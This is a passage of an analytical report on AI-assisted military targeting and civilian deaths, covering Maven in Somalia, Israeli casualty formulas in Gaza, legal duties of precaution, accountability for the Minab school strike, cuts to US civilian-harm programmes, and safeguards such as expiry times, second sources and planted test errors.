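| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The additional strikes account for 35 to 46 of the 54 extra deaths, depending on whether the calculation uses the earlier or the later rate of deaths per strike.

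The increase in risk per strike is less certain. If nine of the earlier strikes and 31 of the later ones harmed civilians, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the risk had not changed. The minimum death counts also seem to include weaker reports. They total 104 for the two periods, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only deaths with fair evidence or US confirmation.

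Much else changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely.

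In one strike from the later period, people made the mistake without automated help. On April 1, 2018, a drone attack on a pickup truck killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a task force had watched live video and logged each adult male who got in or out, but mistook the woman and child for a man. The task force never knew how many people it had killed. The Pentagon investigation found that the task force had followed standard procedures.

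Maven's role is better documented in one case from Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software had found a real vehicle, so if Barakat was telling the truth, the mistake was to treat the people inside it as a threat.

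Nobody outside the Pentagon knows which of the 153 strikes in Somalia used Maven. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the detection accuracy of Maven's first models was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the models were trained on drone footage from there. The study acknowledges that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about the role of AI.

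### Which comparisons could isolate automation

To measure the effect of software, researchers would need to compare strikes that differ in little besides their use of software. No published comparison does this.

| Comparison | What else differed | Can it isolate automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza in 2023 and Mosul in 2017 | Army, rules, bombs, reporting | No |
| Gaza in May 2021 and October 2023 | Casualty limits, number of strikes, range of targets | No, because Israel used targeting software in both |
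| Gaza before and after the limit was halved in November 2023 | Ground fighting, evacuations, bomb supplies | No, but it could help measure the effect of the limit |
| Somalia before and after December 2017 | Rules, level of approval, contractors | No |
| Strikes with and without software in the same weeks, under the same rules | Possibly the kind of target | Yes, if the targets are similar |
| Phone-based and drone-based estimates for the same houses, checked against the dead | Nothing important | Yes, for the estimate only |

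The Post reports that Israel used data science to hit 450 targets in the 11-day Gaza war of 2021. Civilians killed in that war died alongside an average of eight relatives, compared with 14 in October 2023. The army had targeting software in both wars, so having it can't by itself explain the increase. Much wider use of the software against junior militants might explain it, along with the looser limit under which the army considered it lawful to bomb them at home.

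Only a military could make the last two comparisons, and it would need a record of which strikes used software. US Central Command (Centcom) appears not to keep one that its investigators can use. When Airwars asked about a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, a Centcom spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had played a part, but then said Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

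### The claim that software reduced the harm

The Israeli military published no figures to support its claim that its tools had reduced collateral damage. Blaise Misztal, who was briefed on the tools in 2021, argued that finding enemy weapons and fighters faster would shorten the war and reduce casualties. The war had lasted 14 months when the Post published his argument. It might have lasted longer without the software, but nobody has offered evidence that it would have.

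American claims are similar. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians, and a defence official called it a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

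The claim is still plausible for some uses. Two people told the Post that Israeli estimates combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. An army could prove that this combination works better than phone signals alone by publishing the average error of each method, without revealing any targets.

Software could also reduce the deaths in each strike and still raise the total. For example, 100 strikes that kill six civilians each cause 600 deaths, but 300 strikes that kill four each cause 1,200. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, predicts this kind of outcome, arguing that AI widens the range of people and objects that armies consider targetable and so may produce more targets rather than better ones.

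### How the United States built a system to learn from civilian harm

In August 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to prevent, record and respond to civilian harm. Specialists joined the commands and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before a strike, they might watch who went in and out of a building to tell a headquarters from a school, or suggest a smaller bomb (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). Afterwards, they assessed reports of deaths and drew lessons from them.

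The plan also included a shared database of civilian harm, due to open on October 1, 2025. It could have provided counts of actual deaths to test US estimates against. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the military had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. Progress had already been slow. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

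Official counts can come close to outside ones when the military investigates. In its casualty report for 2025, the Pentagon accepts that US strikes killed 80 civilians at Yemen's Ras Isa port, where Airwars had counted at least 84. It also accepts 68 deaths at a detention centre and five in a strike in Sanaa, where Airwars had counted three or four. The military learned of all three incidents from Airwars. But Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) says the group documented at least 30 incidents in the same campaign, with at least 224 deaths.

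In Somalia, US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007, while Airwars estimates 91 to 167. US Africa Command accepts responsibility for a death only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that a US strike caused it. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that the command applied this standard to 10 to 12 reported deaths in November 2025 and did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. The standard may be reasonable for assigning responsibility, but the counts it produces are a poor basis for testing a model. If planners had expected 50 deaths since 2007 and compared that with the official count, they would conclude that they had been far too cautious.

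### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, a senior Pentagon official and the Army Secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the military had already stopped funding the database and lost or reassigned many of the staff. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

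Reported staff numbers differ, partly because they cover different groups. Fadel and Bowman report that the number of specialists across the military fell from more than 150 to about two dozen, while a Politico report summarised by natoaktual.cz says it fell from about 200 to fewer than 40. The Center's staff fell from 40 to nine. At Centcom, which ran the war in Iran, the team shrank from 10 to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

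The Pentagon said it would move the work into the combatant commands, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that restructuring explained some of the disruption. That is hard to believe, because Centcom has only one specialist left. Hegseth's staff had asked the combatant commanders to choose between a 65 percent cut, one small central office and abolition, and all of them opposed cuts.

Software has taken over some of the work. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed it up. Truthout reports that service members now use Maven and AskSage to assess the civilians around a target. If Maven also recommended the target, the same error could affect both the recommendation and the assessment.

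The loss of the database mattered during the war in Iran. In May 2026, the war's US commander said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The inspector general's report, published at about the same time, listed the end of the database's funding among the reversals. By late August, Bowman's sources said scores of incidents in Iran, many of them Israeli strikes, deserved at least an initial review. The Center's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate the Minab school strike.

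The programme's future was unsettled in late 2026. A proposal would restore the number of specialists to about 70, less than half the earlier total, but Hegseth had not signed it by August 31. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting of an allied group on protecting civilians that it had co-founded. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Adam Smith, who told Driscoll in May that the cuts broke the law, is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

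## What the law of war requires of an automated estimate

JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* points out that no rule in the law of war deals specifically with using AI to choose targets, so the general rules apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, takes the same view in its *FAQ Artificial intelligence in military domain*. An army may therefore use a statistical estimate of civilian deaths. The dispute over Gaza is about whether Israel could rely on such an estimate and still meet its duty to take feasible precautions.

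### The case against a neighbourhood average

Just Security argues that Israel breached this duty when it applied the phone-based average for a whole sector to individual houses. The army could have obtained better information before it struck. It kept using the formula after US officers and its own analysts had warned that it was unreliable. It also seldom counted the dead, although a count would have shown whether the warnings were right.

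The first charge depends on a duty to look for information. In 2000, a committee of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewing NATO's bombing campaign there, concluded that commanders had to "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". Just Security argues that investigators should judge such a system objectively, by whether its methods were reasonable. Under that test, an army could breach the duty through negligence, or by choosing not to find out, without wanting to harm anyone. An officer who calculated the casualty estimate correctly would have no defence if a drone already overhead could have shown him children in the yard.

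The warnings matter because they affect what commanders could foresee. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher, makes a similar argument about Lavender in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. She writes that it is unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards if civilian deaths are foreseeable. Her argument doesn't apply directly to the casualty formula, because an attack on a lawful target can be legal even when the attacker expects some civilian deaths. But after senior officials were warned that the estimates could be badly wrong, they had less reason to assume that an estimate of four meant about four people.

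The third charge has the weakest legal basis. Just Security concedes that no treaty clearly requires armies to review strikes afterwards, and that the practice of those that do hasn't created a binding custom. It relies instead on the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. That phrase comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that neither Israel nor the United States has joined. Their definitions of precautions leave out "constant care" and don't require "all" feasible precautions. The ICRC regards both elements as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

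Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that attackers can't obey the law unless they can foresee how their tools will perform, and that this requires rigorous testing before use. By that standard, an army should not rely on a casualty formula that it has never checked against past strikes.

### Two Israeli precedents

Just Security also cites a December 2006 ruling by the Israeli Supreme Court, which held that targeted killings were neither always lawful nor always unlawful and that each one had to be assessed separately. Just Security quotes the court's demand for information that "has been most thoroughly verified". The longer passage in JURIST's *Israel high court rules some targeted killings legal* (2006) shows that the court was discussing the identity and activity of the person the army wanted to kill. The court placed a heavy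 burden of proof on the army. The ruling is therefore a better argument against a 20-second check of a name from Lavender than against a poor estimate of how many other people are in the house.

The inquiry into the killing of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch, bears more directly on counting civilians. On July 22, 2002, Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the house in Gaza City where he was staying. It killed Shehadeh, his wife, his 15-year-old daughter and another Hamas member. The Israeli government says 13 uninvolved civilians were killed, while Just Security says 14 bystanders died. Most of the civilians were in a garage and huts next to the house.

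The Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, an official summary of the inquiry, describes how this happened. Officials had twice called off an attack because Shehadeh's daughter was with him. The Israel Security Agency had spent a long time gathering intelligence on Shehadeh but had only a few days to find out who was in the buildings around him. Its information about those people was incomplete and inconsistent, and the people who approved the strike didn't understand well enough how uncertain it was.

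The commission found that Shehadeh was a lawful target but that the harm to civilians was, in hindsight, disproportionate. It listed the pressures on the planners, including the threat he posed, the risk of losing him, the shortage of time, and the danger that more surveillance would expose the operation. It wrote that these reasons "may explain the failure, but not justify it". It told the agency to gather more intelligence on bystanders and to tell everyone involved about any gaps in that intelligence. According to Just Security, the commission also concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the planners had put enough resources into examining the likely harm.

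The Gaza formula can hide the same kind of gap. Members of a family often leave or stay together, so a house with an estimate of five may be more likely to hold either 10 people or nobody than to hold five. A commander who sees only the estimate can't tell that it is an average of two very different possibilities.

The commission's findings don't bind a court, and the Shehadeh operation differed greatly from the bombing in October 2023. Planners had days to prepare an attack on one very important man. In 2023, the army was fighting a large war and had far more targets. But most of these targets were much less important than Shehadeh, so the army had less reason to strike before it knew who was with them.

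### What the army could answer

The Israeli military had not explicitly addressed the legality of the statistical method when Just Security published its analysis, so the article sets out the military's likely arguments. One is that the military couldn't feasibly get more precise information early in the war, and that an estimate was better than no data. Another is that Hamas made Israeli precautions more difficult by using civilians as shields and failing to protect them.

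The army could also argue that investigators are supposed to judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The presence of 52 people in the Malaka house therefore doesn't prove that the officer who approved the strike broke the law. But a reasonable commander also looks for information that is reasonably available, and a general who has heard that a method is unreliable can't plead ignorance as a junior officer who hasn't heard this could. The junior officer might have acted reasonably in using a method that his superiors should have stopped.

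Just Security accepts that the two replies may be valid in some cases, "perhaps even in many". It objects to a general authorisation that lets officers attack without considering what other intelligence is available. If an officer asks for a drone before an urgent strike and learns that none is free, he has at least considered a better source, and the formula may be the best method available to him. A general authorisation lets him use the formula without asking. Just Security argues that a routine failure to look at buildings can't be excused in a territory as small and closely watched as Gaza. This argument is persuasive, although a drone in the air may already be protecting troops. The army's records of drone activity would show how often one was free.

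Hamas's conduct may make a particular precaution impossible, for example if fighters shoot down the only drone that could watch a house, but it doesn't cancel the duty to take precautions. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations to civilians, including that duty.

### When the attacker sets the pace

Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Human Rights Watch takes this definition from a 1996 treaty protocol on mines and booby traps. The definition doesn't distinguish between time pressure from the enemy and time pressure the attacker creates.

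Human Rights Watch argues that if an army chooses an AI-supported way of fighting that leaves less time to verify targets, it shouldn't be able to use the lack of time as an excuse. The group cites no court ruling that settles this, so its position is best understood as an argument about how to apply the existing rule.

The counterargument is that speed often has military value, and the definition explicitly allows for military considerations. A fast opening attack may destroy missiles before the enemy can move or fire them. No rule requires an army to fight slowly enough to check every target as thoroughly as it could in peacetime.

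The two sides could agree on many cases by asking what the attacker would have lost by waiting. If a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, people could die if the army waits even ten minutes. If a junior militant sleeps at home most nights, the army could usually watch the house this evening and strike tomorrow. It might lose track of him, but that is a much smaller loss to weigh against the lives of his family.

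The answer also depends on whose decision is under review. Suppose an army has 10 drones to spare, which give it 240 hours of observation a day, and its general demands 440 strikes a day. If each house needs an hour of observation, 200 strikes will go ahead without it. The officer handling one of those strikes can truthfully say that no drone was available. The general could have demanded only 240 strikes, and can't rely on the officer's excuse because the duty to verify targets falls on those who plan attacks as well as on those who approve them.

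The Shehadeh inquiry gives Human Rights Watch some support. Although Shehadeh caused part of the time pressure by moving house often, the commission rejected it as a justification. An army that creates its own time pressure seems to have a weaker case. But the commission also cited time pressure among its reasons for not disciplining anyone. It said planners could shorten the procedures in an emergency, as long as they respected the essence of the legal principles.

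The facts also weaken the excuse, because hours often passed before a strike in Gaza and planners had days before the one in Minab.

Woodcock and Dorsey are concerned that armies could gradually weaken the standard for judging commanders just by adopting the software. Investigators compare a commander with other reasonable commanders. If most armies start approving targets within seconds, a check that takes an hour may begin to look unreasonable, and people may come to see more civilian deaths as honest mistakes. Investigators could avoid this by asking what a longer check would have found and what the army would have lost by waiting, regardless of what other armies were doing.

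### Fixed limits and the value of each target

A strike can fall within a civilian casualty limit and still be unlawful, because proportionality depends on the value of the particular target. Suppose the limit is 20 civilian deaths and two strikes are each expected to kill 15 civilians. One would stop a rocket crew that is about to fire on a crowded town, while the other would kill a recruit who guards a warehouse. The first might be proportionate, but the second would almost certainly be excessive.

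Comparing an estimate with a limit can also cause officers to overlook precautions. If waiting until a family goes out would reduce the expected deaths from four to zero without losing the target, the officer should wait. But four is far below a limit of 20, so the comparison gives him no reason to consider waiting.

Israel took some account of a target's value, accepting many more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders than on junior militants. But ranking targets this way is much less precise than judging each case, because "junior militant" could include both a man who fires anti-tank missiles and one who delivers food.

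Geoffrey Corn, an American legal scholar, has replied to this kind of criticism of the US cutoff values. He explains that they determined when a commander had to refer the decision to someone more senior, and were never meant to define how much harm was proportionate. An officer whose estimate was below the cutoff still had to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage. US planning rules support this account, since they forbid basing a decision on casualty estimates alone.

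Corn is right about the purpose of the US values, but in practice a limit can replace the proportionality judgment. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that a fixed limit saved them from judging each strike, while the Israeli military says it weighs every target individually. The strike files could show who is right, but the military has not published them. If officers sometimes refused to bomb a junior militant when the estimate was 15 civilian deaths and the limit was 20, because killing him did not justify 15 deaths, they were weighing each case. If they approved every such strike, the limit had replaced their judgment.

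Andersin objects more broadly that these systems produce statistics, whereas proportionality requires human judgment. A commander still has to form some expectation of how many civilians will die, and a well-tested estimate can help with that, but no formula can decide whether killing a particular fighter is worth those deaths.

The ICRC takes a similar position in a submission to the United Nations. It says that decision-support tools may help reduce civilian harm if properly designed and used. It adds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision.

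### Who is answerable for a shared error

Blame for the Minab strike could fall on the analyst whose remark never reached the targeting database; the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintained that database; Palantir, whose platform recommended the site; or the Centcom commanders who ordered the strike.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so the United States could have broken the law even if no officer committed a crime. After the first findings appeared in March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) called the strike a violation, not just "a blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately targeted a school full of children.

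Investigators judging the state's conduct can combine what its various officials knew. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should have known of the risk because analysts had raised doubts about the site. They also describe a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst says that developed targets were supposed to be revalidated every three to five years. He says analysts routinely warned senior staff that records had gone years without review, and the leadership considered this acceptable. If he is right, the agency's leaders knew about the general problem even if they had never heard of Minab.

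Criminal guilt is personal, so a prosecutor has to prove what a particular commander knew or did. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo asks whether commanders escape criminal responsibility if the strike was a mistake. Other writers disagree. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Minab Revisited* (2026) argues that the strike does not necessarily meet the standard of wilfulness in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the attack may be criminal if it resulted from recklessness. The UN investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

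The reported alerts about old data are especially important because they could help distinguish recklessness from negligence. A reckless commander knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, whereas a negligent commander fails to notice one he should have noticed. If a commander dismissed a specific warning that the Minab record was out of date, the case for recklessness would be fairly strong. It would be weaker if he had seen the same general alert on hundreds of entries, and weaker still if nobody had shown him any alert.

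US military law may offer a more practical route to prosecution. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, a prosecutor could use Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers failure to obey orders and dereliction of duty. The prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone intended to hit a school. The article could apply to an officer whose job was to revalidate the record but never did. It would be harder to apply to the analyst who noticed the changes and wrote them down, unless that analyst also had a duty to get the database corrected.

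Palantir's position is different because it neither owned the data nor ordered the strike. Human Rights Watch says that under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in armed conflicts. These principles are not binding law. A contract can make the government responsible for keeping the data up to date, as Palantir's apparently did, but it can't relieve military planners of their duty to verify targets. The ICRC says that the people using a system, not the system, must comply with the law.

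The software is still relevant to what each person should have known. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions the preliminary inquiry's attempt to separate human error from the technology, because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information. Relying on it to do so was easier to defend if they had been trained to expect this than if they had only assumed it. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that such systems make it harder to trace who had which information, but that the legal responsibility remains.

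In the Shehadeh case, the commission blamed agencies for failing to pass information to one another and found that nobody had committed a crime. It recommended no measures against individuals, partly because those who decided on the strike had expected proportionate harm, and partly because many years had passed and the two senior decision-makers had left their posts. The Jerusalem Post's *Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel* reports that Yesh Gvul, an Israeli group that supports soldiers who refuse to serve in the occupied territories, called the report a whitewash and vowed to petition the High Court. The commission also recommended that officials transcribe every meeting at which they decide on a targeted killing and keep the transcript until any outside review is over. The transcripts would help investigators establish which officials knew about a gap in the intelligence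 before they approved a strike.

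## Ways to keep checks effective when decisions come fast

Organisations other than armies have also sped up decisions until their checks stopped working. Official inquiries or detailed records show how similar problems arose at a welfare agency, a missile defence force, a stock trading firm and a software company.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same mathematical flaw as the Gaza occupancy formula. The government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

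Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half with no income. The software would average her correct yearly total and assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, which is wrong for all of them. For the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, it would count A$13,000 of undeclared income, although she had reported everything correctly.

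Before Robodebt, a compliance officer normally examined each discrepancy and could get pay records from the employer. The scheme removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that government lawyers had advised against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

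The scheme lasted for years even though people who received false debts could complain, produce their payslips and eventually get refunds. A family killed because of a low occupancy estimate can't report the error, so an army has to look for such errors itself.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed and flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board, and on April 2 they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

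The British inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were too broad for the threats in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it didn't respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had no link to the wider air picture because their communications equipment hadn't arrived.

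A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot units were deployed, which gave the system millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate could therefore cause several shootdowns.

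Like the officers who used Lavender, the crews accepted a machine's classification without separate evidence. But the crews believed a missile was flying towards them and that waiting could kill them, while an officer deciding whether to bomb a sleeping man's house did not face that danger.

It is less clear whether the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 for the same reason. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis system marked the airliner with a fighter's icon and that the crew deferred to the system. Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for overriding a correct identification. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending, which supports Kahn and colleagues' account.

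### Knight Capital and circuit breakers

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had copied new trading software to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, where an old, unused function started running again. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, that server made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

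Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the firm had no procedure for shutting the system down quickly. Staff guessed at the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which increased the losses. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for inadequate controls.

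Stock exchanges have rules, known as circuit breakers, that stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop. US exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, stops again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

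These breakers didn't help Knight, because the market as a whole never fell far enough that morning to trip them. A breaker works only if it measures what is going wrong. It can also change people's behaviour before it trips. China introduced a market-wide breaker on January 4, 2016, and it ended trading early that day and again on January 7. Regulators suspended it the next day, after critics said investors had rushed to sell before the halt.

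An army has an advantage over Knight because it can usually stop bombing with one order. But it has to count the dead to notice that something is wrong, whereas Knight could see its losses within minutes.

### AI-written code and its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Colleagues normally review such changes before they go into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each of them completed per month.

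The company reached the target in the tenth month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

| Share of code changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

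If the earlier shares still applied in early 2025, the number of changes that drew a written comment rose about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, while the number without one quadrupled. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review, and approved most of the extra changes without comment.

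The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have done well. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems, so this result rules out only a sudden drop in quality. The study also covers only one company, with unusually generous AI budgets.

The company measured success by completed changes per engineer, which rewarded volume just as a quota of approved targets does and didn't show that reviews had become less thorough. However, engineers can reverse a bad code change the next day, so the company could accept less review.

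### An expiry time on every estimate

An expiry time limits how old information may be. Each target record and civilian estimate includes the time of the evidence behind it. After a set period, the software blocks the target from going forward until someone adds newer evidence.

The right period depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose an army will accept a 10 percent chance that a household has changed since the last check, and that changes happen once every ten hours on average:

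expiry time = −ln(1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 1 hour

With one change every 50 hours, the estimate could stay in use for about five hours. By either standard, the check made seven hours before the November 2023 strike in Gaza would have expired. Buildings change use much more slowly. If 1 percent of fixed sites change use each year, a three-year expiry would keep the share of changed sites on the active list below 3 percent.

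The rule would have protected the school in Minab only if it had blocked the target, since commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old records. Because earlier reviews had left the school's entry uncorrected, an analyst renewing a record should have to enter the date of a new image and state the building's current use. If one click were enough, analysts in a hurry would renew records without checking them.

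The drawback of a three-year rule is a shorter list. A team that can refresh 1,000 records a year can keep only 3,000 current. If it has 5,000, the other 2,000 are unavailable until someone checks them. Analysts would have to choose which sites matter most, and a commander who suddenly needed a site with an outdated record would have to wait or take personal responsibility for an exception.

### A fresh look before release

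Even a recent casualty estimate can't show who has entered the building since it was made. Someone with the authority to call off the attack can watch the target through a drone or aircraft camera just beforehand. This catches late arrivals, targets who have left, and some buildings that obviously don't match their description in the target file.

A ten-minute look at each target takes much less drone time than an hour of observation. For 440 targets a day, it comes to about 73 hours, or roughly three drones in the air around the clock instead of 18, not counting travel between houses. But ten minutes at 5 a.m. will seldom reveal a sleeping family. The last look works best as an addition to an earlier count, because it can show that the count is wrong but can't replace it.

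Checking a target from the air is also risky where the enemy can shoot down aircraft. On the first day in Iran, a drone circling over Minab might not have survived. A satellite image from an earlier school day could have shown children in the yard without risking an aircraft, but the satellite has to pass overhead at the right time. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, so people can arrive at the target after the last check before launch. Some Tomahawks can be redirected in flight, but this helps only if someone is still watching the target.

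### A second source that fails separately

To guard against shared-source errors, analysts can label every fact in a target file with its origin, and commanders can require a second source that doesn't trace back to the same phone, informant or register.

An army can test whether two sources are independent by counting how often they disagree. If two independent sources each give the wrong house for a man 10 percent of the time, one will be right and the other wrong in 18 percent of cases (2 × 0.10 × 0.90). If analysts find disagreement in only 1 percent of files, either the sources are much more accurate than the army thinks or one was copied from the other. A sudden rise in agreement would also be suspicious.

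Good second sources are scarce, so some correct targets will have only one source, and officers will have to leave them alone or find more evidence. This makes the two-source rule tempting to drop at the start of a war, as Israel reportedly did when it began requiring one piece of human intelligence instead of two. An army could keep the rule for houses and schools and relax it for a missile launcher in an open field, where a mistake is likely to kill fewer civilians.

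### The upper end of the estimate

Officers could compare the civilian casualty limit with an estimate high enough that the true toll should seldom exceed it, so that fewer strikes pass the limit because their tolls were underestimated.

Planners can calculate the upper end of an estimate from past strikes. Suppose an army has checked 200 strikes and found that 20 of them killed more than three times as many civilians as planners had predicted. If planners estimate that a new strike will kill four civilians, the upper end is 4 × 3, or 12, and about nine in ten similar strikes should kill no more than that. If the limit is 10, the officer would have to refer the strike to a superior, even though the estimate of four is below the limit.

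The rule also gives the army a reason to improve its estimates. If drone footage reduces the factor from three to 1.5, the upper end of the estimate for the same house falls to six, and the officer can approve the strike.

Tripling the estimate wouldn't catch every disaster. For the Malaka house, it would raise the hypothetical estimate of 3.2 people to 9.6, still within a limit of 10 and far below the 52 people inside. The phone network was down that day, so the army would have needed a separate and much larger multiplier for outages.

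The main drawback is that officers hold back some strikes that really were within the limit. Commanders could also cancel out the safeguard by raising the limit from 10 to 30. And an army that doesn't count the dead has no record from which to calculate the factor.

### Planted errors

Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into a real baggage X-ray to see whether the screener notices. An army could do the same with target files. It might plant a file on a teacher who shares a militant's nickname, or on a clinic that an old record lists as a depot, and count how many of these files reviewers reject.

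If reviewers catch 10 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 25 percent, give or take about 13 percentage points. If they also reject 30 genuinely wrong targets in the same period, then at that rate the files probably contained about 120 wrong targets, and reviewers missed about 90 of them. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

The test can detect rubber-stamp approval and show whether the reviewer or the procedure is at fault. If an officer is only allowed to check that a voice is male, he will miss every planted file on a male shopkeeper, however carefully he listens, and replacing him wouldn't help. Planted files may also improve review itself, since people search harder when they find something more often.

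A planted file could lead someone to bomb the clinic, so the software must remove the file as soon as the reviewer has decided, and must never be able to pass it to a strike planner. Planted files also take up time. If one file in 20 is planted, a team checking 500 a day would spend 25 checks on fakes. Reviewers may also resent planted files or learn to recognise them.

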